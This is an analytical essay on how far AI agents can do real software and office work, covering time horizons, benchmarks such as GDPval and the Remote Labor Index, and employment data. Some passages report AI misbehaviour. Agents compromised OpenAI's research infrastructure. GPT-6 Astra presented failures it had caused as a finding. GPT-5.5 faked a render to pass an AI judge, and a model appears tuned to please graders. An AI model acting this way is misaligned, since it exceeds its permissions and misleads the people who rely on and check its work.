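The more useful success rate depends on how the agent is used. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued in May that 50% is a low bar that gives employers little information about reliability. This is right if nobody will check the work, but when checking is quick, an agent that succeeds half the time can be worth using. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At 50% success the expected time is 1 hour 45 minutes, so the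 researcher works 1.7 times as fast. If describing and checking take an hour and a half, the researcher saves no time on average. Quick checking may explain why OpenAI's researchers run so many agents that fail so often.

The record also lacks a human comparison, because nobody has reported how often OpenAI's researchers would complete the same tasks, from the same instructions, in the estimated time. In METR's patch study, maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so human work would have missed an 80% standard there. A 16-minute horizon therefore shows that the agents are unreliable, but not how much less reliable they are than the researchers.

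### Whether the gap is widening

If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by 18 months at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months.

Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. The published rates for March and October seem at first to support this.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
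|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Real tasks, 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold over the same seven months. The gap between the benchmark and workplace horizons would have widened about 1.5-fold at 50% success and threefold at 80%.

OpenAI's overall capability scores do not explain the difference. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, that rate would double the 80% benchmark horizon every 3.7 months. The models score better on the internal version than on Epoch's, so the true benchmark trend may be somewhat slower.

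However, the 19-month figure is extremely sensitive to a single success rate. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. Worse performance on long tasks would have lengthened the 80% horizon by making the fitted curve steeper. Naam's estimate should be less sensitive to any one number because he could draw on OpenAI's results for other task lengths. But he measured growth over only four months, about one doubling on the benchmark trend, and an error of a few points in a success rate could hide much of that growth.

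OpenAI also tightened security during those four months. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service its training jobs ran in and restored it with significant new restrictions. In August, it moved work on the Astra model into more secure environments. Extra permission requirements and blocked connections are the kind of obstacle that makes short tasks fail, so they may have held down the 80% horizon without making the models less capable. OpenAI has not said whether they did.

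The 80% horizon could recover just as abruptly. In the earlier example, reducing the share of doomed tasks from 15% to 5% would raise the 80% horizon from one hour to three without any change in the model. Better tools and clearer instructions could achieve that reduction within months, so slow growth in the 80% horizon is a poor basis for forecasting several years ahead.

### Two reasons the comparison may be unfair

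METR's and OpenAI's human times may not be comparable, because METR times newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. Naam accepts that this could make METR's times up to ten times as long, but says the gaps he found are larger. A tenfold correction would close the gap with Mythos Preview at a 50% success rate and most of the gap at 80%, though it would leave about a threefold difference from Naam's 9-hour extrapolation.

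This reply works only if OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its own experts work. OpenAI describes the estimates only as the time a human would take. An AI working from a task description could easily estimate the time a competent outsider would need, in which case the correction would remove much less of the gap. The correction also cannot explain a widening gap unless experts' advantage over newcomers is growing too.

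The second reply is that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so overall success rates understate the progress. Suppose agents complete 40% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and 80% of their tasks are routine. Their overall success rate is 34%. If they improve to 70% on routine tasks and 30% on difficult ones, but only 40% of their tasks are now routine, the overall rate is 46%. That is a rise of 12 points, although success rose by 30 points on routine tasks and 20 on difficult ones.

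OpenAI found that staff delegated higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on, but the mix also shifted toward easier kinds of work. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, staff used them notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the second report. If a fifth of all tasks moved from building infrastructure (43% success) to monitoring (79%), the average success rate would rise by 7 points without any improvement in the models. OpenAI warns that part of the measured gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger, because that would require success rates over time for tasks of the same kind and length.

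A change in the mix is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since success doubled in one bracket and rose 2.7-fold in the other. Progress on real work has therefore continued at both lengths, but it lags behind progress on benchmarks. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents in October 2026 could handle real tasks about as long as the benchmark tasks GPT-5 could handle at its release in August 2025, a lag of 14 months. At 80% success, they had not yet matched the 20 minutes o3 reached on the benchmark in April 2025, so the lag is at least 18 months.

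If the real 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a 40-hour working week around July 2028. The 80% horizon, doubling every 19 months, would not reach 40 hours until about 2038. The later date is unreliable because it extends a very uncertain rate for more than a decade. But the gap shows how much depends on whether companies can fix the ordinary failures that spoil short tasks or will need an engineer to supervise every group of agents and catch those failures.

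## Tests on office work outside software

Company leaders who expect AI to replace software engineers usually expect lawyers, accountants, analysts and designers to follow within a year or two. Few employers in those fields have published records like OpenAI's, so most of the evidence comes from tests that compare AI's work with a professional's. AI beats the professionals more often than not on some of these tests and fails almost every task on others.

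### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its own employees do. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave agents some of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 26 October 2026) reports results from a larger version of this test. It covered five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. A model's score is the share of Epoch's criteria for human work that it met. At 100%, Epoch would be happy to hand over the task.

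In the 17 November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and graded their work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two roughly tie on the ECI, an index built from standard benchmarks, so the index did not reflect a large difference in how useful they were to Epoch.

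Two Claude models met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. A contractor knows little about how Epoch likes things done, so a skilled model with little of that context should meet the contractor standard before it meets the one for employees.

A pilot experiment from the October round shows how a model can fail without any obvious error. GPT-6 Astra had to test several AI models, and it set their token budget, the maximum amount of text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the models would have answered 70% of the questions correctly with enough room, and the limit cut off runs at random, counting those runs as wrong would lower the score to 55%. But the limit would probably cut off the longest runs, and so distort the results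 most on the hardest questions. A simple automatic check would have passed the experiment because the code ran and produced numbers, while a careful researcher would have wondered why a fifth of the answers were blank.

Other failures came from poor judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed too much into a chart, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check their output would not have helped much.

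The finding that no model passed any task understates what models can do, because Epoch removes tasks once models can do them. It dropped a basic charting task from the October round after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The test will therefore keep showing failure until almost no tasks are left.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in the earlier round, in October. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's next model closed about half of the remaining gap, while OpenAI's closed none of it. Although they come from one research organisation and few offices do similar work, these results are unusually hard to dismiss as artificial.

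### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers far more occupations. According to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, choosing ones in which people do a substantial amount of work digitally. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a pricing spreadsheet and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average.

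Other experts then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. At the launch in September 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so it won more than twice as often as it lost.

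The more recent scores compare models only with one another, so they don't measure how often a model would beat a person. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, nine points ahead of Muse Wonder Full, which means Opus would win about 51% of their direct comparisons.

OpenAI has also moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But both models averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, so either the gain was too narrow to help there or Epoch's test was too small to detect it.

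### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

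When the test came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI calculated that it would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that the freelancers had earned. That share is lower than 2.5% because Manus mostly succeeded on the cheaper projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the later results.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
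|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Part of the rise comes from a better setup. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The newest had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that reviewed the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the developers had already extended the time limit and added software. Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. The newer models probably account for most of the recent gain.

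In the formula behind the ECI, steady growth in capability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by the same factor each month. On the RLI, the automation rate rose from 2.5% to 16% in less than a year. The odds therefore rose about sevenfold, doubling at least every 4.2 months. At that pace, the automation rate would reach 50% about ten months after Fable 5's result and 90% after almost two years. This pace overstates the progress of the models alone because the setup also improved, but the scores don't suggest that progress is flattening.

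### Why one test showed 74% and another 4%

In February 2026, a reader could have concluded from GDPval that AI had overtaken office workers, or from the RLI that it could do almost none of their work. Results on APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work from the company Mercor, fell in between.

| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Information supplied | Best score, February 2026 |
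|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | Relevant files among many irrelevant ones | 30% |
| RLI | Mostly design, video, audio and other media | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | 4% |

Task length explains less of the difference in scores than it seems to. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but not the highest score, and models do no worse on the RLI's long projects than on its short ones. Missing information cannot explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI either, because both provide everything needed to do the tasks.

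The main difference is probably the kind of output. GDPval tasks usually require text, spreadsheets or slides, which models can produce directly or by writing code. One RLI project was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, which took 30 hours. These projects require software that agents still operate clumsily, and good judgment of how the result looks or sounds. Agents also had to use free programs where a freelancer might have used Photoshop.

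The origin of the tasks also matters. Experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, whereas the RLI's were real commissions. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are now set in the past, such as a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model can look up what happened.

Neither score measures the share of office work that AI can do. The RLI includes only work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, which leaves out most of what lawyers and accountants do. GDPval covers more of that work, and over half of its tasks involve research, but it leaves out the cluttered files and client discussions of a real office. Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI will automate most white-collar tasks by August 2027 looks almost fulfilled if judged by GDPval, but far from fulfilled if judged by the RLI.

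### Time horizons outside software

METR found that time horizons were also growing exponentially in fields outside software, though at very different levels. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's would lag by about two years if both kept growing at the recent pace.

But if the field's horizon doubles every seven months while software's doubles every 3.6, the ratio between them will grow about ninefold in two years. Company leaders' forecast of a one- or two-year lag can therefore be right only if the gap is modest today and the two horizons grow at similar rates.

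The time-horizon scale does not work on the RLI. A time horizon makes sense only if AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay flat or rise slightly with the time a project took the freelancer. Fable 5's success rate is 15.8% and is no higher on shorter projects, so it has no 50% horizon on this work. Models cannot reliably transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, yet they take only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

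With only 38 successes, a mild downward slope could be hard to see, and the pattern may change as models improve. But if the pattern holds, AI will take over mixed office work one kind of task at a time, as it acquires the skills each one needs, and a trend in task length will be a poor guide to when that happens.

### How far software tools reach

The simplest reason to expect a short lag is that office workers already do much of their work in software. An agent that can write code can also clean data, fill in a spreadsheet or build a presentation. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex got the best results on the RLI with little added beyond the ability to see the screen, click and type.

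Agents are also getting better at using ordinary programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the best model scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows.

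So some skills plainly do transfer. The doubts concern the parts of office work that better software skills would not help with.

### Whether graders can replace automatic tests

AI companies could train models to grade work that no program can check, and some office work suits this well. An AI grader can check whether a memo contains the required facts, as in APEX-Agents. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives a zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Companies could reward models for avoiding such errors, much as they reward them for writing code that passes its tests.

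Judging overall quality is harder, even for people. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that human experts agreed only 71% of the time on a subset of tasks. Adding graders can correct for random disagreement like this, but not for a blind spot they all share. If graders choose independently between two options and agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of five is right 96% of the time.

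AI graders seem to have such blind spots. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened each RLI project and decided whether a client would accept it, and set its strictness using results from older models. The judge was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so people rejected at least 65% of the work it approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right program and inspecting its geometry, which is the kind of skill that agents lack.

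Training a model against such a judge would reward fakes. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra already shows something like this, since it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like but often misreads what the user wants. That is one writer's impression, but it would help explain why the model did better on OpenAI's tests but not on Epoch's.

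For RLI, however, the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, and a critic model improved the agents' work during the test. Imperfect graders can therefore be useful, particularly if people keep checking samples of their verdicts. Grading this way costs more and takes longer than running a test suite, which suggests that progress will continue but be slower than in software.

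### Facts that are scattered or unwritten

Many offices have no equivalent of a codebase to give an agent the context it needs, and models score very low on tests that scatter the facts across many sources. AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would last several weeks, along with thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

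GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, is a similar test. In one task, models have to analyse a private equity deal using about 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that the best model at launch passed 12% of the tasks overall, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose the 11 fields because the most capable AI would be most valuable in them, so the score does not represent the whole economy. After later releases, GPT-6.2 Astra led the ranking despite being bad at software engineering.

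All-or-nothing scoring makes the work behind these results look worse than it is. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model has an independent 84% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all 20 only 3% of the time. If its chance on each rises to 97%, it will meet all 20 54% of the time. So a model could improve steadily for a year with little change in its score, then suddenly seem to master the job. Real criteria are not independent, and the last few are usually the hardest, so the rise would be slower.

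Companies can fix scattered context by giving agents access to their files, and models should get better at searching them. But no search will turn up context that nobody recorded, such as a client's dislike of long reports. Companies could start recording more meetings and decisions, as software teams already do, but that requires people to change how they work, which will take longer than installing a new model.

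### Clients and colleagues

In all three tests in the February comparison, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result, with no chance to ask questions. Brand and Burnham point out that people usually go back and forth with a client to learn what the client wants and respond to feedback. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in jobs that consist largely of negotiating, reassuring or persuading people. The tests may also understate what a model could do, since asking the right question can prevent a failed project.

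AI can already make some progress on vague instructions. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments plan to build. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the service's first issues. This took initiative as well as research, but finding paying customers is a separate problem.

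Mollick calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition leaves out interacting with other people, and he says most jobs fall outside it because using a computer is only one part of them. Agents can write emails and join chats, so interacting with people is less of an obstacle where colleagues already work mainly in writing than where a client is paying for a person's judgment or wants somebody to hold responsible.

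### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that AI's inability to learn on the job is a major obstacle to automating office work. Employees become valuable through months of practice and correction, while a model starts each task with only its training and whatever information someone gives it. Patel was still making this case in his February 2026 interview with Amodei. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had made the same point about the agents in the first RLI test. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* quotes him as saying that they lacked long-term memory and could not learn from experience.

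The usual answer is to save a firm's past work, corrections and style rules in files that the agent reads before each task. One advantage over training a person is that every copy of the model can use a lesson as soon as somebody writes it down. This approach works best for lessons that people can put into words, such as which accounting category to use.

Epoch's chart is a small but direct test of the harder case. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style but missed their main common feature, restraint. Hong and colleagues found more generally that models were worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, so records help only if the model can learn from them what a good employee would.

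But a model may not need to learn on the job if the next version can already do the work. Epoch started using Fable 5.1 for basic charts because it was good enough without months of coaching. This may happen often with skills that many employers want, because AI companies have a reason to train for them. It is less likely with the habits of a particular client or team, because developers won't see them.

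Every test described here starts the model from scratch on each task, so none can measure how much an agent would improve after six months in the same office. An employer could find out by giving an agent and a new hire the same work and the same corrections and comparing how quickly each stops repeating its mistakes.

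## Employment and adoption so far

If AI could already do most of the work of engineers and other office workers, employers should have started to need fewer of them. Total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has held up so far, but young people are finding it harder to get into them. Steady employment doesn't prove that AI can't do the work, because firms may have been slow to use it, or AI may have increased demand for the work by making it cheaper.

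### Developers in the United States and India

The number of Americans whose jobs involve a lot of programming, about 3.7% of US employment according to The Decoder, is still growing. But Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that growth slowed sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that weakness in the industries that employ coders did not explain the slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, report the estimate that AI reduced growth by about 3 percentage points a year compared with a world without it. After three years, that would mean about 9% fewer coders than otherwise. The estimate could also include the effects of anything else that hit coders in particular at around the same time.

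US job postings for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026, while postings overall fell 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the latest year's increase. Employment of early-career developers has fallen 20% since generative AI spread, according to Stanford figures cited in UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics nevertheless projects that the number of developers will grow from 1.72 million in 2025 to 1.89 million in 2035, or about 1% a year. This is hard to reconcile with the company leaders' predictions.

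In India, demand for developers is falling. Business Today's *Banking jobs jump 52%, software jobs fall 12%* reports that software postings on Indeed fell 12% in three months, the largest drop of any occupation, while postings rose in nearly 80% of occupations. In June, People Matters' *Software job postings fall 12.3% as AI reshapes tech hiring in India* had reported a similar three-month fall. Indian technology postings are still above their pre-pandemic level, while US postings are recovering from a low level.

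Outsourcing may connect the two trends. Orosz describes a traditional company with more than 10,000 developers that outsources over half of its software development. It has set up an AI team to end the outsourcing through better tools and by hiring its own staff. If many Western firms did this, AI would eliminate jobs in India and create some in the US, and neither country's figures alone would show the total effect.

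### The payroll study of young workers

Some of the most detailed evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, using GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those of the same age in the other three.

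Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell about 11% in the exposed groups and grew about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers became less likely to leave exposed jobs.

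Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds that unemployment since 2022 has risen slightly less in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.85).

The study's headline figure has gone from 13% to 16% to 19%, but this overstates how quickly the gap grew, because the first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for firm-wide changes and the third is an unadjusted comparison. Without that adjustment, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next 11 months. The adjusted estimates still point to a decline for young exposed workers, but they now depend more on the details of the method.

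A common objection is that employers hired too many people when borrowing was cheap and stopped when it became expensive. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Software fits this explanation well. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* shows that developer vacancies more than doubled during the boom and then fell faster than in any other field.

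It explains the payroll gap less well. Removing computer occupations from the data leaves the estimate essentially unchanged, and removing technology firms shrinks it only slightly. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points, but this test is weaker than it seems because the sensitivities come from pre-2020 data and mainly reflect industries that produce goods. The timing is more persuasive. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. That gain was gone by November 2022, and employment then fell roughly another 17 points, continuing to fall long after interest rates had peaked.

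Education is a bigger problem for the study, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9. This could mean recent graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling. It could also mean AI is best at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a national Census Bureau survey. In professional, information and financial services, however, it was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The finding therefore looks much stronger for white-collar industries than for the economy as a whole.

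Even if AI caused the gap, its size hasn't closely tracked AI's abilities. It began to open when the best models had time horizons of a few minutes and could not have replaced a junior analyst. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured rose at least eightfold, while the gap grew from 15% to 19%. Some firms may have cut back because of what they expected AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were using.

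### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test outside software because the work happens by phone and text and the possible savings are large. *Where will call center workers go* estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and would cost pennies with an AI agent. It also argues that the number of calls is roughly fixed, so cheaper calls would not create much new work. If AI could handle most calls and customers accepted it, employment should be falling fast.

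Call center employment is falling slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest one. Before that, it had not fallen year over year in any quarter since 2009. In the US, the number of customer service representatives has dropped 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

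Call centres could have cut staff much faster without dismissing anyone. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that 30% to 45% of US call centre workers leave each year. At the lower rate, a call centre that stopped hiring would lose about half its staff in two years. Employers are evidently still replacing nearly everyone who leaves.

The contact centre workforce in the Philippines, one of the industry's main locations, was still growing in 2025, from 1.62 million to 1.68 million (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). An industry leader there said this contradicted the idea that AI displaces workers. But the global decline began in high-income countries, so the Philippines could gain work that is moving offshore even as the global workforce shrinks.

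Growth in Philippine outsourcing is also weakening. Contact centre revenue rose 7% in 2025 while employment rose 4%. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July the association for the wider outsourcing industry cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The industry employed 1.90 million people in 2025, so the lower end of the new target would mean a loss of jobs. Philippine employers can suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, and unions say thousands are suspended, so job losses could take time to appear in the figures.

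AI's limited share of the work helps explain the slow decline. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta, which sells AI to call centres, in which AI resolves 9% of support conversations alone and shares another 76% with people. If the 9% are mostly short, easy enquiries, they would have taken less than 9% of staff time, roughly in line with a 5% fall in jobs. In a separate survey, 82% of consumers preferred human support. Some companies that dismissed their call centre staff soon had to rehire them, so AI's limited capability is still part of the obstacle.

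### Why adoption can lag behind capability

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that even very capable AI would change employment slowly. In related slides, Narayanan describes speed limits at every stage, because developers have to turn a new method into a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations, laws and norms have to adapt. He compares this to the electrification of factories, where owners had to reorganise production before electric motors made much difference. He expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

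Trust and liability slow the process further. A company is accountable for faulty software it releases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think today's AI is too unreliable for firms to release critical code that nobody has tested and understood. Even if AI became reliable enough, society could still choose to keep people accountable through liability law and regulation. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

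Accountability may not protect many jobs. A crane needs an operator, but it replaces many people carrying loads. Similarly, a law requiring an engineer to approve each release would preserve the role, but it wouldn't determine how many engineers a company needs unless it also required them to check the code in detail.

Narayanan and Kapoor also divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product the team can vouch for. They think AI has already shortened most of the building work, so even perfect code generation would change little. Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In that study, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

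The effect of the tasks left to people is easy to calculate. If AI does a share *a* of a job and makes that part *s* times as fast, then:

output per worker = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 90% of the job instantly, a/s is zero and output is 1/0.1, or ten times what it was. Output can then rise further only if AI takes over some of the remaining 10%. If people also have to check AI's share, and checking takes a tenth of the time they used to spend doing that work, output is only 5.3 times what it was.

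The formula fits the GitHub result if writing code made up about 26% of the work behind a release, since making that part eight times as fast raises output by 30%. That share is within the range found in surveys of developers' time. The match can't be exact, because much of the extra code may be of little value and releases vary in size.

The tasks AI cannot do limit output, and those tasks can change. Narayanan and Kapoor say that once AI takes over a decision, that decision no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. Even if that is true, the harder decisions may not need as many people. Verification also includes testing, which agents already do. There is evidence that capability alone hasn't overcome these limits yet, but the claim that it can't is much stronger.

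### When cheaper software protects jobs

The Jevons paradox could protect engineers' jobs if cheaper software raises demand enough to outweigh the labour saved on each product. TPRI (2026), a report from Boston University, points out that automation also raises demand by improving quality and making new products possible. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with farming, where machines destroyed jobs because people can eat only so much. The amount of software in the world, however, has grown a millionfold.

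The result depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call its elasticity, ε. If engineers become *g* times as productive and prices fall in proportion, then:

number of engineers = original number × g^(ε − 1)

Suppose productivity doubles and the price of software halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers want 2.8 times as much software and firms need 1.4 times as many engineers. If it is 0.5, customers want only 1.4 times as much and firms need 29% fewer engineers. Prices will usually fall by less than half, because they also cover marketing, computing and profit.

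Demand has to grow faster and faster to protect jobs as AI takes over the last few tasks.

| Share of the job AI does instantly | Output per engineer | Engineers needed if demand quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times as many |
| 75% | 4 times | the same number |
| 90% | 10 times | 40% as many |
| 99% | 100 times | 4% as many |

At first, a fourfold rise in demand doubles the number of engineers, but the same rise can't prevent heavy job losses once AI does 90% of the work. If AI does all of it at lower cost, extra demand creates no work for engineers, because AI can meet that demand too. Growing employment today is therefore weak evidence about employment at higher levels of automation.

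Demand may also respond less in some markets than in others. In the mobile-app part of the GitHub study, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before, perhaps because apps compete for limited attention. Business software has more room to grow, since companies can still automate many processes that people now do by hand.

Customers might also build the extra software themselves. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, cite an international survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey didn't measure how much money this involved, and purchased software has still grown as a share of US investment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people without engineering skills will take over software development, because earlier languages such as COBOL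 and SQL raised the same hopes. The comparison only partly holds, because those languages still required users to write code, whereas an agent can write it from a description. However, someone still has to judge whether the result is safe to rely on.

### Faster adoption and new firms

Agents are spreading faster than some earlier technologies did. Orosz notes that smartphone app stores opened in 2008, but the slow-moving airline Ryanair didn't release an iPhone app until 2014. In early 2026, he found traditional manufacturers introducing agents at the same time as start-ups. UA.News reports that agents are now involved in one in three pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

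This is a serious problem for any forecast based on how slowly older technologies spread. A firm can buy access to an agent in minutes, and the agent works with the firm's existing computers. Reorganising work around the agent takes longer, but some firms have started. The head of engineering at a 200-year-old agricultural company told Orosz that its teams were shrinking from six to ten people to three or four.

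New firms can skip much of the reorganisation because they have no old software to adapt and no large staff to retrain or dismiss. At Orosz's conference, Atlassian's technology chief admitted to buying a personal laptop because company rules made it hard to install new tools. A start-up founder on the same stage joked that this was the best answer to investors who worry about competition from big companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more technical and more senior teams. The researchers' own payroll data would largely miss such firms, since few employers in the sample have fewer than ten workers.

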